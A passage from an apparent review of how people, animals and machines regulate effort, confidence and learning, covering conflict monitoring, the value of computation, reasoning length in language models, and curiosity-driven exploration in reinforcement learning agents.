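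People also seem to fall well short of the best study schedule. In a 1972 experiment by Atkinson, which Metcalfe and Kornell describe, learners who chose which German words to study did 53% better than learners who studied words at random. When a computer chose half-learned words instead, the gain was 108%. But Atkinson had advised the learners to study words they did not know, which may have discouraged them from favouring half-learned ones.

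### Effort and caution

Someone naming the ink colours of words also has to settle how hard to concentrate. Botvinick and colleagues, whose measure of conflict rises when incompatible responses are active together, proposed a control rule to go with it. After each trial, their model adjusts the strength of control, which is the extra support that the current goal gives to the relevant information:

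next control = k × current control + (1 − k) × (a × conflict + b)

The constants a and b convert conflict into a level of control, so that control rises after high conflict and falls after low conflict. The constant k sets how slowly control changes. With k at 0.5, control moves halfway towards the level set by the last trial's conflict. With k at 0.95, it moves a twentieth of the way.

The rule reproduces several findings about people. In the flanker task, people respond to a central letter and ignore its neighbours, which may call for the same response (HHHHH) or a different one (SSHSS). Mismatched neighbours interfere less if the previous trial was also a mismatch. In the simulation, conflict on the first mismatch concentrates attention on the centre, which reduces interference on the next. In the Stroop task, words interfere less with colour naming when mismatched words are common. The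 simulation shows the same effect because frequent conflict keeps control high.

People also tend to respond more slowly and more accurately for a few trials after an error. In the model, an error happens when random noise gives the wrong response a head start. The right response keeps gaining strength after the wrong key is pressed, so both are briefly active. This conflict makes the model respond more cautiously on the next trial, even though it never compares its answer with the correct one.

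Botvinick and colleagues chose the constants separately for each task to fit the data, so the simulations show that a conflict loop can produce these patterns, but they don't show that people use one. Surprise may explain some of the patterns better than conflict does. In *Post-error slowing*, Notebaert and colleagues (2009) made a task so hard that correct answers were rare, and found that people slowed down after correct answers rather than after errors.

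A rule that meets conflict with more effort has the same defect as studying the hardest words longest, because it has no way to give up. Shenhav, Botvinick and Cohen (2013), in *The expected value of control*, replaced it with a calculation of costs and benefits:

expected value of control = Σ P(outcome, given the control applied) × value(outcome) − cost(control)

The value of an outcome includes its immediate reward and a discounted share of what the agent expects to gain later. The agent compares possible control signals, which differ in strength and in the task they favour, and picks the one with the highest expected value. The effort a signal requires lowers its expected value. Shenhav and colleagues cite experiments in which people avoided mentally demanding tasks and gave up some reward to do so.

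Suppose a correct answer pays 10 cents, an error pays nothing, and moderate and strong effort feel like losing 1 and 3 cents.

| Situation | No extra effort | Moderate effort | Strong effort | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 cents; chance correct 60%, 85%, 95% | 6.0 | 7.5 | 6.5 | Moderate |
| 30 cents; same chances | 18.0 | 24.5 | 25.5 | Strong |
| 10 cents; chance correct 50%, 52%, 55% | 5.0 | 4.2 | 2.5 | None |

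The last row describes a task on which effort hardly helps. Conflict might be highest there, in which case the conflict rule would keep raising control, but the expected value of control is greatest when the agent stops trying. The expected-value theory is harder to test than the conflict rule because nobody observes the cost of control directly. Unless researchers measure that cost independently, they can explain almost any level of effort by assuming a suitable one.

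### The dispute over the anterior cingulate cortex

Both theories place the monitoring in the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, an area near the midline of the frontal lobe. Brain scans show more activity there on mismatched Stroop trials than on matched ones. Shenhav and colleagues describe recordings from single neurons in patients awaiting surgery on this area. The neurons fired more when conflict was higher, and after the surgery the patients no longer adjusted to conflict from one trial to the next.

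The main objection is that mismatched trials take longer, and the area is more active whenever a response takes longer. Beldzik and Ullsperger (2024), in *A thin line between conflict and reaction time effects*, describe a study that compared matched and mismatched trials with equal response times and found no difference in activity. When the researchers chose trials so that the matched ones were slower, the matched ones showed more activity. Weissman and Carp (2013), in *The Congruency Effect in the Posterior Medial Frontal Cortex*, used a task with only one possible response, so no other response could compete. They also concluded that time on task explains the activity better than conflict does.

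Yeung, Cohen and Botvinick (2011), in *Errors of interpretation and modeling*, replied that the comparison of trials with equal response times wrongly assumes that mismatched trials always involve more conflict than matched ones. A response on a matched trial may also be slow because of conflict. This is a fair reply, but it also means conflict and response time will be hard to separate in most experiments.

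Beldzik and Ullsperger recorded brain activity during Stroop and similar tasks. After they corrected for response time, a conflict effect remained in the pre-supplementary motor area, next to the cingulate. They linked the cingulate instead to preparation for expected conflict. *Distinct Roles for the Anterior Cingulate and Dorsolateral Prefrontal Cortices During Conflict* reports that cingulate activity falls with practice, even though conflict still slows responses about as much as before. It proposes that the cingulate evaluates outcomes.

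The expected value of control can accommodate many of these findings, perhaps too many. Brain scans showed more activity on a mismatched trial when it followed a matched trial, while the single neurons fired more when it followed another mismatched trial. Shenhav and colleagues count both results as support, treating the first as a sign of monitoring and the second as a sign of choosing how much control to apply. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning reconciles surprise, value, and control in the anterior cingulate cortex* (2025) offers a single model for surprise, value and control, and *Misspecified models create the appearance of adaptive control during value-based choice* (2026) disputes evidence that learning models explain the area better than control models. People may well use conflict to regulate effort even if they don't detect it in this area.

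### How fast to learn

An agent that has just made a wrong prediction must decide how much to change its beliefs. In the simplest learning rule, the learning rate sets the size of the change:

new estimate = old estimate + learning rate × (outcome − old estimate)

If the estimate is 0.5 and the outcome is 1, a learning rate of 0.1 gives a new estimate of 0.55, and a rate of 0.5 gives 0.75. A high rate lets the agent adapt quickly to changes, but it also makes the agent respond more to noise.

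Pearce and Hall (1980), in *A model for Pavlovian learning*, proposed that an animal learns faster about a signal whose consequences recently surprised it than about one whose consequences it predicted well. Their evidence included rats that first heard a tone followed by a weak shock. When the shock became stronger, these rats learned the connection between the tone and the stronger shock more slowly than rats whose earlier training had used a light. The tone had become a reliable predictor, so the rats had apparently stopped paying attention to what it predicted.

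Raising the learning rate after recent errors fails when outcomes are random. Someone who bets on a fair coin is wrong half the time, so their learning rate stays high although there is nothing left to learn. Yu and Dayan (2005), in *Uncertainty, Neuromodulation, and Attention*, therefore separated two kinds of uncertainty. Expected uncertainty is the known unreliability of a cue, such as a forecast that is wrong one day in five. Unexpected uncertainty arises when there are more errors than this known unreliability would explain, which suggests the situation has changed. They proposed that the brain signals expected uncertainty with acetylcholine and unexpected uncertainty with noradrenaline.

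In their model, the agent should conclude that the situation has changed when

unexpected uncertainty > expected uncertainty / (0.5 + expected uncertainty)

The threshold rises from 0.17 to 0.44 as expected uncertainty rises from 0.1 to 0.4, so an agent that knows its cue is unreliable needs stronger evidence before it abandons the cue. The formula is specific to the modelled task, but the principle is more general.

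Behrens and colleagues (2007), in *Learning the value of information in an uncertain world*, tested whether people adjust their learning rates in this way. Participants chose repeatedly between two coloured options. In a stable phase, one colour was correct 75% of the time. In a volatile phase, the better colour was correct 80% of the time, but the colours swapped roles every 30 or 40 trials. People's choices implied a higher learning rate in the volatile phase. Between swaps, outcomes in the volatile phase were slightly more predictable than in the stable phase, so people were not simply responding to noisier outcomes. Activity in the anterior cingulate cortex followed the estimated volatility, so volatility is another quantity that the area might track.

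An agent has to infer both noise and volatility from the same errors. Piray and Daw (2021) point out in *A model for learning based on the joint estimation of stochasticity and volatility* that an agent that neglects one will mistake it for the other. The order of the errors helps distinguish noise from volatility, because random errors fall on both sides of the estimate, while errors after a lasting change tend to fall on the same side until the estimate catches up.

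### Confusion

Confusion can lead a learner to think harder or to give up. In *Confusion can be beneficial for learning* (2014), D'Mello, Lehman and colleagues deliberately confused learners as they discussed the flaws in scientific studies with two animated characters, a tutor and a fellow student. In some conversations the characters contradicted each other or both said something false, and the learner had to decide who was right. The false statements were corrected later in the conversation.

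Learners scored substantially higher on later tests, including tests that applied the ideas to new cases, when their answers straight after a contradiction showed that it had confused them. Contradictions that did not confuse them made no difference. Learners' own reports of confusion hardly changed in response to the contradictions, so a system that relied on asking them would have missed most of the confusion.

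The researchers could assign contradictions at random, but they couldn't control who became confused. Learners who became confused may have been following the argument more closely, which would also have raised their scores. So the evidence that confusion itself helped is weaker than the paper's title suggests.

Confusion also seems to help learning only if the learner resolves it. In *Confusion and its dynamics during device comprehension with breakdown scenarios* (D'Mello and Graesser, 2014), people read about everyday devices, such as an electric bell, then had to work out why one had failed. People whose confusion partly cleared while they worked did better on a later test of how the devices functioned than people whose confusion persisted. Those who already understood the devices better would have found it easier to clear up their confusion, so this comparison doesn't prove that resolving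 confusion caused the difference. The result does fit an account in which unresolved confusion turns into frustration and then boredom, at which point the learner stops trying.

### Opting out in animals

Animals cannot report their confidence, but they can decline a test. In *The uncertain response in the bottlenosed dolphin* (1995), Smith and colleagues trained a dolphin to press one paddle for a tone of 2,100 hertz and another for any lower tone. A third paddle let the dolphin skip to an easier trial. The dolphin used this third paddle mostly for tones just below 2,100 hertz, where it often made mistakes.

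In *Rhesus monkeys know when they remember*, Hampton (2001) showed monkeys a picture and tested their memory of it after a delay. On most trials, a monkey could choose whether to take the test before it appeared. A correct answer earned a favourite food, and declining the test earned a less attractive one. On the other trials, the monkey had to take the test. The monkeys scored higher on tests they chose than on tests they had to take, which suggests that they declined when their memory was poor. They also declined more often when Hampton had shown them no picture.

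Foote and Crystal (2007), in *Metacognition in the rat*, gave rats a similar choice. The rats heard a burst of noise and could either judge whether it was short or long or decline the test. They got a large reward for a correct judgment, nothing for a wrong one, and a small, certain reward for declining. They declined more often when the noise was of intermediate length, and on difficult trials they were more accurate when they had chosen to take the test than when they could not decline.

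Critics reply that such results do not require an animal to monitor itself. Suppose past rewards have made an animal strongly inclined to answer "short" to very short noises and "long" to very long ones, but less inclined to give either answer to noises in between. Declining always earns a small reward, so the animal also has a weak but constant inclination to decline. If it follows its strongest inclination, it will decline in the middle. Hearing also varies from trial to trial, so the animal will decline most often when a noise happens to sound intermediate, which are the trials it would have got wrong. Simulations by Smith, Beran and colleagues (2008) and by Le Pelley (2012) reproduced the main results with learned associations of this kind.

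Later experiments made this explanation harder to apply. In one, monkeys received feedback only at the end of each block of trials, and out of order, so they could not easily connect a reward with a particular stimulus. Kornell, Son and Terrace (2007) taught monkeys to bet on their answers in perceptual tasks, and the monkeys then bet sensibly in a new memory task. An association between certain stimuli and certain bets would not transfer in that way, but an association between an internal state, such as hesitation, and a low bet might.

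Rats that have chosen an odour port wait longer for a delayed reward when their choice was correct. Fleming (2024), in *Metacognition and Confidence*, cites an experiment in which inactivating the orbitofrontal cortex, an area above the eyes, impaired this kind of behaviour. The rats' choices between odours stayed as accurate as before, so the area seems to matter for using confidence but not for the judgement itself.

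Human infants show similar control before they can talk about their minds. Goupil, Romand-Monnier and Kouider (2016) found that 20-month-olds who had to point to a hidden toy turned to a parent for help more often when they had probably forgotten where it was.

### When the signals mislead

People can regulate themselves badly because they infer their confidence from cues. Koriat argued in 1993 that when people cannot recall a fact, their feeling that they know it depends on how much related information comes to mind, whether or not that information is correct. Fleming extends this to confidence in general, arguing that people combine evidence about the task with a model of their own abilities, so a faulty model will produce faulty confidence even in someone who performs well. Temporarily disrupting part of the prefrontal cortex can change people's confidence judgements without changing their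 performance, which we would not expect if confidence were a direct reading of performance.

One common cue is fluency, the ease with which something is recalled or perceived. Fluency often accompanies knowledge, but it can mislead. Rhodes and Castel (2008) showed people words in large or small type. People expected to remember the large words better, but they recalled both sizes about equally well.

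In *The mismeasure of memory* (Benjamin, Bjork and Schwartz, 1998), people answered easy general-knowledge questions and predicted which of their answers they would later recall without seeing the questions. They expected to remember the answers that had come quickly, but remembered more of the ones that had taken effort. Although speed was a sensible sign that they knew a fact, it misled them about whether they would remember having given the answer.

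A misleading cue can also trigger the wrong action. Reder and Ritter (1992) gave people arithmetic problems and less than a second to choose between recalling the answer and working it out. People who had often seen a pair of numbers tended to choose recall because the numbers were familiar, even when a new operator made the problem one they had never solved.

Overconfidence is the best-known fault in people's sense of certainty. When Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1977) asked people general-knowledge questions, they were wrong about one time in five when they said they were certain. Gigerenzer and colleagues (1991) found that much of this overconfidence disappeared when questions were drawn at random from a familiar domain instead of being selected to be tricky.

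How well confidence predicts accuracy depends on which questions are selected, because confidence may follow agreement more closely than truth. Koriat found in 2008 that people were more confident in answers that most other people also gave. The popular answer to an ordinary question is usually right, so confidence predicts accuracy, but on questions that mislead most people, confidence was higher in wrong answers than in right ones. He proposes that people draw repeatedly on a shared stock of information and judge how consistently it favours one answer. Agreement among a language model's sampled answers has the same weakness as a sign of accuracy, since the samples can agree on a wrong answer.

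People act on their confidence even when it doesn't match their accuracy. Desender, Boldt and Yeung (2018), in *Subjective confidence predicts information seeking in decision making*, asked people to judge the average colour of a group of shapes. They designed two versions of the task that people got right equally often, but people felt less confident in the version where the colours varied more, and they asked to see more evidence before answering.

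Confidence may also be partly a feeling. *Does it feel right?* (Voodla, 2026) reports experiments in which people rated how pleasant or unpleasant they felt after a visual judgement. These ratings tracked their accuracy in much the same way as confidence did. Voodla also found that a brain signal that appears just after errors varied with confidence. The signal did not explain why difficult or less fluent tasks lowered confidence, so reported confidence must draw on other information as well.

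### What carries over to machines

A controller that gives the most time to the hardest problems will repeat the "labour in vain" that Nelson and Leonesio found in people, who gained little or nothing from extra study time on hard items. Allocating time by recent progress avoids this and needs only a record of past estimates, but it will stop too early on problems whose solutions come suddenly. An artificial agent that learns faster after every error will adjust to random noise unless it also estimates how much error to expect.

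The cingulate dispute shows that a signal that rises on difficult problems may be measuring only how long the system has been working. An engineer can easily check this in a machine by comparing problems that took equally long and seeing whether the signal still predicts errors. Desender and colleagues' design changes confidence while leaving accuracy alone, which shows whether confidence drives behaviour. The same test on a machine would distinguish a signal that the agent uses from one that merely accompanies its decisions.

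The animal experiments show that an agent can act on uncertainty without language or a concept of its own mind. A learned habit of declining certain inputs may be good enough for a machine that keeps receiving the same kinds of input. The habit will probably fail on new kinds, so a designer should test a model on unfamiliar tasks, like those that helped clarify the debate about monkeys, before relying on it to decline inputs.

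Some of the human findings apply less well to machines. People find mental effort unpleasant and avoid it even when it would benefit them. For a machine, more thinking uses computing time and money and causes delay. Its designers can measure and state these amounts, so they can calculate when another step of thinking is worth taking.

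## When further thinking is worth its cost

Designers can penalize a machine for thinking longer, but the machine still needs a rule for when to stop. The simplest rule is to gather evidence until it favors one answer over the others by a large enough margin. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) works out how large that margin must be.

### Stopping at a threshold

Suppose an agent must choose between answers A and B, which it initially considers equally likely, and each observation favours the right answer 60% of the time. An observation favouring A is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as likely if A is right as if B is right, so it multiplies the odds on A by 1.5, and an observation favouring B divides them by 1.5. The odds therefore depend only on the difference between the number of observations for A and the number for B, so 20 for A and 12 for B give the same odds as eight for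 A and none for B.

An agent that accepts a 5% risk of error needs odds of 0.95/0.05, or 19 to 1:

1.5^lead ≥ 19

A lead of seven gives odds of 17 to 1 and a lead of eight gives 26 to 1, so the agent stops once one side leads by eight. It will then be right 96% of the time.

In this example, Wald's test takes 37 observations on average. A majority vote over a fixed number of observations would need about 75 to be as accurate, because it cannot stop early when the evidence is one-sided. Wald and Wolfowitz proved in 1948 that no test with error rates as low needs fewer observations on average than Wald's.

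The rule is a threshold on confidence, so it fails when the confidence is wrong. If the observations are no better than coin flips, one side will still reach a lead of eight, after 64 observations on average. The agent will then be 96% confident in an answer that has a 50% chance of being right. An agent that correctly treats its evidence as weak avoids this mistake but may think for a very long time. With observations that are right 51% of the time, it needs a lead of 74, which takes about 3,300 observations. The rule does not consider whether a better answer is worth that many observations.

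### The value of computation

In 1991 the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald brought cost into the rule by treating each step of thinking as an action with an expected payoff. In its simplest form, the value of a computation is:

value of computation = expected value of the best choice after the computation − value of the best choice now − cost of the computation

The agent carries out the computation with the highest value and stops thinking when no computation has a positive value. By this formula, a computation that cannot change the agent's choice is never worth doing, even if it would make the agent more confident.

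*Learning to select computations* (Callaway, Gul and colleagues, 2017) takes the full definition from Russell and Wefald. It also counts the benefits and costs of all the thinking that would follow if the agent continued optimally. Calculating this requires looking ahead through every possible sequence of results, so many systems use the simple formula above, called the one-step approximation, which treats each computation as if it were the last.

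Wald's example shows how much the cost matters. Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and each observation costs 0.01.

| Lead at which the agent stops | Chance of being right | Average number of observations | Value after costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 1 | 0.59 |
| 2 | 69% | 3.8 | 0.65 |
| 4 | 84% | 13.4 | 0.70 |
| 8 | 96% | 37.0 | 0.59 |

The agent does best when it stops at a lead of four. Waiting for a lead of eight gives a more accurate answer, but the total penalty for observations is then so large that the agent does no better than one that stops after one observation. If the penalty per observation is 0.001 instead, the best lead is 11.

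The one-step approximation makes the agent stop too early here. The first observation is worth making, because it raises the chance of being right from 50% to 60%. Suppose it favours A. The next observation will either extend A's lead to two or tie the score, and neither result would give the agent a reason to switch to B. The one-step formula therefore assigns no value to the second observation, and the agent stops with a 60% chance of being right when the best policy would have reached 84%.

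*Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) proves that the one-step rule may stop too early but never too late, because whenever it favours more thinking, the best policy does too. The rule makes no error if each computation helps less than the one before. Thinking often has diminishing returns, but some algorithms need preparation before their answers improve, and others start improving again after switching to a new method.

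The approximation can still be useful. Russell and Wefald (1989), in *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning*, showed that its assumption fails in general, but their Othello program used the approximation to choose which positions to examine. The program soundly beat a standard search that evaluated positions the same way, while examining significantly fewer of them.

Hay and colleagues reduced early stopping in a program for the board game Go by estimating the value of a whole batch of simulations of one move. The program stopped when no move's simulations were worth the computation and saved the unused ones for later turns. On a small board, it won up to 64% of its games against a version with the usual search method. The advantage was greatest with a moderate number of simulations per turn. Stopping early led to bad moves when there were too few simulations, and the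 saved simulations added little when there were very many.

### The cost of deciding how to think

Looking further ahead would correct the early stopping, but it uses the time the agent is trying to allocate. Horvitz and Breese (1990), in *Ideal Partition of Resources for Metareasoning*, therefore treat how to split time between planning the work and doing it as a separate decision. That decision also takes time. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (2015) describes the resulting infinite regress, in which each level of reasoning needs another level to decide how long it should run.

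Deciding how to divide thinking time is hard even if the agent knows exactly what its thinking will achieve. *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems* (Conitzer and Sandholm, 2003) gives the example of a newspaper that has a few hours each night to improve its delivery routes in three cities. With five hours, the best plan is to spend three on the first city and two on the second, which saves 2.5 units of money. With six hours, the best plan is to spend all of them on the third city, which saves 4 units. A planner that allocated one hour at a time would miss this, because the third city's savings come late.

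Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing time in this way is NP-complete, which means no known algorithm solves every case in a time that grows only moderately with the size of the problem. Small cases are still manageable, and the problem is easy if returns always diminish. Deciding what to think about is also hard in general when the results are uncertain.

Callaway and colleagues' method learns in advance how to approximate the value of further thinking. If more thinking never makes decisions worse on average, its benefit lies between the gain from one step and the gain from learning everything relevant at once (the value of perfect information). The method takes a weighted average of such quantities and subtracts a weighted penalty for thinking. It finds the weights by testing different ones on practice problems.

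In one test, an agent predicted which of two outcomes would occur and lost points for each piece of evidence it gathered. The learned rule scored 20% higher on average than the one-step rule and came within about 5% of the best possible score at every penalty size. The one-step formula exactly matched the true value of computation when the penalty was large. The value of perfect information mattered more with a small penalty.

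Callaway and colleagues also simulated an emergency manager who has 24 hours to decide which of 10 or 30 cities to evacuate before a tornado. Evacuating a city costs 1, failing to evacuate a city that is badly hit costs 20, and the initial chance of a bad hit is 10%. One reassuring weather simulation lowers that chance to 5%, where evacuating and staying have the same expected cost, so the one-step formula assigns the first simulation no value. A second reassuring simulation lowers the chance to 3.3%, which makes staying the better choice.

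Each weather simulation took between 15 minutes and 16 hours, while choosing the next one took a few milliseconds. The learned rule led to better decisions than dividing the simulations equally among the cities, even after accounting for the time it used. This comparison leaves out the computation used to train the rule. The method also requires an exact description of how each computation could change the agent's beliefs, which a language model doesn't have for its own reasoning.

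People may use a similar approximation. In *Rational use of cognitive resources in human planning*, Callaway, van Opheusden and colleagues (2022) modelled planning as a series of mental operations, each with a cost, and tracked people's mouse movements to see what they considered. Participants' planning broadly matched the best policy, though with systematic departures, and did not fit any single rule of thumb. Lieder, Callaway and Griffiths (2026) bring this line of research together in *The Rational Use of Cognitive Resources*.

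*Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models* (2024) applied the value of computation to language models. In *Thinking Before Thinking* (2026), an agent built on a language model explicitly decides what work is worth doing next. It beat direct control in every matched comparison at the main budgets, across three frontier models and four benchmarks. Better stopping cannot explain all of the improvement, because the agent also built more of its later work on earlier results.

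### Why low confidence is the wrong trigger

Suppose a right answer is worth 1 and a further attempt at a question costs 0.03.

| Question | Chance of being right now | Chance after another attempt | Improvement | Value after cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.01 | −0.02 |
| Middling | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.15 | +0.12 |
| Hopeless | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.01 | −0.02 |

Only the middling question is worth retrying. A rule that retries whenever confidence is below 0.6 would also retry the hopeless one. That rule still gains 0.10 overall when there is one question of each kind, but when there are ten hopeless questions for every middling one, it loses 0.08 per group of eleven, and never retrying would be better than following the rule.

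An agent deciding whether to think further needs to predict how much another attempt would improve its chance of success. Middling confidence is not a reliable trigger, because it may reflect aleatoric uncertainty, as with the toss of a fair coin. The improvement also depends partly on how the agent will use the new attempt. Suppose each attempt has an independent chance p of being right, and the agent can recognise a right answer when it has one. A second attempt then adds p(1 − p) to its chance of success, which is 0.25 when p is 0.5 but only about 0.05 when p is 0.95 or 0.05. An agent that cannot recognise a right answer might make three attempts and take a majority vote. If all the wrong attempts give the same answer, voting raises its chance of success from 0.70 to 0.78 on a fairly easy question but lowers it from 0.30 to 0.22 on a fairly hard one.

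Another attempt is also worth more when the stakes are higher. If a right answer is worth 10, raising the chance of getting it by 0.01 is worth 0.10, so all three questions merit another attempt. The table covers only the next attempt, so relying on it can lead to the one-step error. If 20 attempts would raise the chance on the hopeless question to 0.90, they would be worth their total cost of 0.60, even though the first attempt alone is not worth its cost of 0.03.

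### Evidence from partly solvable questions

*To Think or Not to Think* (He, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested on which questions the length of reasoning affects accuracy. Three of Alibaba's open Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, answered every question in two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and the harder MATH500, 64 times each. The researchers called a question hard for a model if it answered correctly at most 25% of the time, easy if it did so more than 75% of the time, and partly solvable in between. They then compared longer and shorter answers to the same question.

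Reasoning length had little effect on accuracy for easy questions, where it stayed high, or hard ones, where it stayed low. On partly solvable questions, accuracy peaked when the reasoning was about as long as the average correct answer or slightly shorter, and fell when the reasoning was shorter or longer than that. Three models from other families showed broadly similar patterns, though less consistently.

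This agrees with the three-question example about where thinking time matters, but some of the agreement follows from arithmetic, because a model's accuracy on a question it gets right 98% of the time cannot vary much with length. The partly solvable group was also small, with 25 to 82 of the 1,319 questions in GSM8K, depending on the model, and 20 to 36 of the 500 in MATH500.

The study also measured the length of a single attempt, while the example concerns an extra attempt. On many partly solvable questions, shorter reasoning was associated with higher accuracy, so an agent that always thought longer about such questions could waste effort or even do worse. The agent has to predict whether more thinking will help or hurt, and by how much.

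Long answers are less accurate, but this may be because a model writes more when it is already stuck. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) links extended reasoning to models abandoning correct answers. But *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) compared the answer a model would give if stopped partway through a reasoning trace with the answer it gave after continuing, and found that continuing rarely lost a correct answer. The reported declines in accuracy arose largely because the set of traces still running changed with length. Those experiments covered only mathematics and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

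He and colleagues also trained models to reason at different lengths, rewarding right answers and adding either a penalty or a bonus for length. The penalty shortened the reasoning, and accuracy rose on many partly solvable questions but hardly changed on most easy and hard ones. The bonus lengthened the reasoning but had mixed effects on partly solvable questions, and the models increasingly repeated themselves later in training. This is better evidence that length matters than the comparison of natural answers, although training can change more than length.

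Their method, CARE, estimates whether longer or shorter answers work better for each question. During training, the model answers a question 16 times, and CARE compares the accuracy of the eight shorter answers with that of the eight longer ones. It rewards length if the longer answers were more accurate, penalises length if the shorter ones were, and ignores length if they tied. The table gives average accuracy and tokens per answer on four mathematics tests. DAST and ALP are earlier methods that adjust answer length according to the question's difficulty.

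| Training | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 40.1%; 11,586 | 52.7%; 11,078 | 52.9%; 11,200 |
| Reward for right answers only | 41.2%; 9,049 | 54.8%; 7,767 | 58.6%; 8,371 |
| DAST | 38.6%; 11,938 | 44.1%; 11,811 | 57.0%; 9,350 |
| ALP | 42.3%; 9,862 | 54.9%; 7,389 | 58.8%; 8,292 |
| CARE | 43.8%; 8,154 | 57.4%; 6,907 | 59.6%; 7,707 |

CARE had the highest average accuracy and the shortest answers at every model size. But its lead over ALP was at most 2.5 percentage points, and three of the four tests have only about 30 questions each, so the evidence against using difficulty as a guide is modest. Much of the reduction in tokens came from ordinary training on right answers.

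CARE shapes a model's habits during training, so it does not give the model a prediction of how much further thinking would improve its answer to a new question. *Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (2026) proposes an experiment that would supply the data for such a prediction by randomly assigning reasoning budgets to a model and measuring how much each increase improves accuracy.

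## Exploration and learning in reinforcement learning agents

A reinforcement learning agent must decide when to stop repeating the best action it knows and try something else. Like taking another step of thinking, trying a new action gives up something now and is worthwhile only if what the agent learns improves its later choices.

When rewards are rare, the agent may never start learning, because it changes its behaviour only in response to rewards. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player crosses rooms full of traps to collect keys and open doors. Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, note that an agent pressing buttons at random finds the first key once every few hundred thousand steps and leaves the first room once every few million. The probability of reaching a reward by chance shrinks with each correct choice required. If a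 reward requires ten correct choices in a row, with four possible actions each time, a random agent needs about a million attempts on average.

The usual remedy is an intrinsic reward, which the agent generates for itself:

total reward = task reward + β × intrinsic reward

The constant β sets how strongly the agent explores. The learning algorithm treats intrinsic and extrinsic rewards alike, so behaviour that produced a high intrinsic reward becomes more frequent. Oudeyer (2018) argues in *Computational Theories of Curiosity-Driven Learning* that such curiosity helps with problems whose rewards are rare or deceptive. A deceptive reward is easy to get but leads away from the best solution.

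Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested agents in a virtual maze of nine rooms with a single reward in the last one. An agent that received only that reward never found it. When the agent also received an intrinsic reward for prediction error, it typically learned to reach the goal every time.

### Prediction error and the noisy television

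Schmidhuber (1991), in *A possibility for implementing curiosity and boredom in model-building neural controllers*, proposed rewarding an agent in proportion to the error of a network that predicts its next observation. A common version is:

intrinsic reward = ‖predicted observation − actual observation‖²

The bars stand for the distance between two lists of numbers, such as the pixels of two images. Places the agent has rarely visited are hard to predict, so the agent gets a high reward for visiting them. As the network learns to predict them, the reward shrinks and the agent goes elsewhere.

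Predicting pixels works badly because many of them change for reasons that don't matter. Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction*, give the example of leaves moving in a breeze, which would keep an agent exploring them forever. They predict features of the image instead. One network learns to identify the action the agent took between two successive observations. The features it learns describe things that the agent's actions affect and leave out most of the rest. A second network predicts the next observation's features from the current features and the action, and its error is the intrinsic reward.

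In their large-scale study, Burda and colleagues ran agents in 54 simulated environments with only prediction error as a reward. Agents using the learned features scored higher than a random agent in 75% of the Atari games, though in a few games the agents did worse than random. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball to knock out bricks, the pattern of remaining bricks becomes harder to predict as the game goes on, so an agent seeking prediction error also collects points. Burda and colleagues suggest that game designers tend to put rewards where players will find something new, so the agents' success may owe as much to the games as to the reward signal.

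Prediction error has a weakness as an exploration signal because random events remain unpredictable. If heads counts as 1 and tails as 0, the best prediction for a fair coin is 0.5, and its squared error is 0.25 on every toss, however many tosses the agent has seen. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a television showing static.

Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-TV problem by putting a television in their maze and giving the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents reached the goal consistently after much longer training. Learned features did not prevent the slowdown, probably because the agent's action changed the picture, so features that identify the action would also have to describe the picture.

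The same problem can arise without a television. Burda and colleagues tested agents on a version of Montezuma's Revenge that sometimes repeats the player's previous action. An agent rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation moved back and forth between two rooms. Near the doorway it could not predict whether one more step would take it through, so its prediction error there never went away. This agent averaged 400 points, while an agent with no intrinsic reward averaged 2,497.

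An agent that seeks out what it can't predict can get stuck even when nothing is random. *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement* (Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta, 2019) describes a robot arm handling a bunch of keys. The keys obey ordinary physics, but predicting where each one will land is so hard that the robot could keep handling them and ignore everything else.

### Rewards for novelty

An agent can explore without predicting the future by counting its visits to each state and giving itself a bonus of β/√N for a state it has visited N times. Counting works only in small worlds. *VIME* (Houthooft, Chen and colleagues, 2016) considers a simulated walking robot whose state and actions take 26 numbers to describe. Dividing each number's range into only ten parts gives 10²⁶ combinations to count, nearly all of which the robot will never visit.

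Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with a pseudo-count. Their agent has a density model, which estimates how probable each game screen is, given the screens seen so far. Let ρ be the probability of a screen before the model learns from it, and ρ′ the probability afterwards. The pseudo-count is:

N = ρ × (1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

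If the agent has seen a screen twice in 100 steps, a model that only records frequencies gives ρ = 2/100 and ρ′ = 3/101, and the formula gives a count of exactly 2. A model that generalises can also give a positive count to a new screen that resembles familiar ones. The bonus was 0.05/√(N + 0.01), which is 0.5 for a completely new screen, 0.05 after one visit and 0.005 after a hundred. In Montezuma's Revenge, the agent learned to pass through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level, and earlier agents had failed to explore most of those 15.

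The density model determines whether a count-based bonus fades when an agent watches a noisy television. Suppose the screen shows 100 pixels, each randomly black or white. The agent will almost never see the same frame twice, so an exact count stays at zero and the bonus never falls. But if a density model has learned from 10,000 frames how often each pixel is black, learning from one more frame raises the probability it assigns to that frame by only about 1%. The pseudo-count is then about 100, and the bonus is a hundredth of its starting value.

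Random network distillation, the method that Burda and colleagues proposed, measures novelty in another way. It uses a target network with random weights that never change, which converts each observation into a list of numbers. A second network, the predictor, learns to reproduce those numbers on the observations the agent has made:

intrinsic reward = ‖predictor's output − target's output‖²

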